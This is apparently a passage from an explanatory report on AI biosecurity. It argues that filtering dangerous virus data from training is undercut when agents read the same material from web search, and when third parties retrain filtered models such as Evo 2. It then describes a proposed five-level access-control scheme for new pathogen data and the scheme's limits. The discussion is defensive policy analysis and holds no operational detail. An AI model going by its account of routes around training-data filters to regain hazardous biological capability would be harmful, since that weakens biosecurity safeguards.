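Filtering training data changes what a model stores, but not its ability to read text in its prompt. When an agent searches the web, the text of the pages it finds goes into the prompt, and the model reads it as it would a document from the user. Filtering therefore can't limit what an agent with a search tool takes in.

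O'Brien and colleagues point out that the agent may add little in such cases, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves. Their test was also easy, since they designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that it could judge between conflicting papers or work out what they omit, where its missing knowledge might still hold it back. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable than these models, so the results are a poor guide to how far good reading can make up for missing knowledge.

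A company that runs its own model can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training the model without the dangerous material, then connecting it to a specialist database only for users the company trusts. This works only if untrusted users can't find the same material on the open web.

### Hazardous data that nobody has published yet

The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left data on viruses out of training, and both models did worse on virus-related tasks as a result. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on some of the missing data, it improved on those tasks. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the general point that third parties can retrain a model on whatever is still on the web.

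In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues therefore propose controlling the data before anyone publishes it. They sort pathogen data into five levels, according to how much it could help an AI model learn to predict or design more dangerous pathogens. The lowest level, which covers the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. At the second level, data providers would keep logs and limit bulk downloads. At the third they would verify researchers' identities, at the fourth approve each use, and at the fifth screen people in advance.

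For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and only results that passed a check would leave it. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way. Unlike a film with DRM, the data never reaches the user's own machine, so the user has no locked copy to break. Training a large AI model inside such a system is expensive because it takes a lot of computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to help pay for it.

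Their rules would cover newly created data, not what is already public. Checking a researcher's identity achieves little if the same file is on a public server and on the hard drives of everyone who has downloaded it. For new data, controlling access at the source also strengthens the other defences. An agent can't fetch a dataset that nobody has posted, and someone who wants to retrain a filtered model would have to find the missing material elsewhere.

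More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data of this kind, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies a similar idea to the AI tools themselves.

In their proposal, Bloomfield and colleagues assume that experimental measurements of how a virus behaves are more useful to a model than its genetic sequence alone, but they acknowledge that some models already make good predictions from sequences. If that becomes common among models, they would have to redraw the levels.

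Data access controls might also slow the response to an outbreak. In a blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone would have to decide that an outbreak was significant, which may not be obvious early on, when sharing data helps most.

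Bloomfield and colleagues also expect the rules to work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar ones, since a dataset posted openly in one country is available in all the others.
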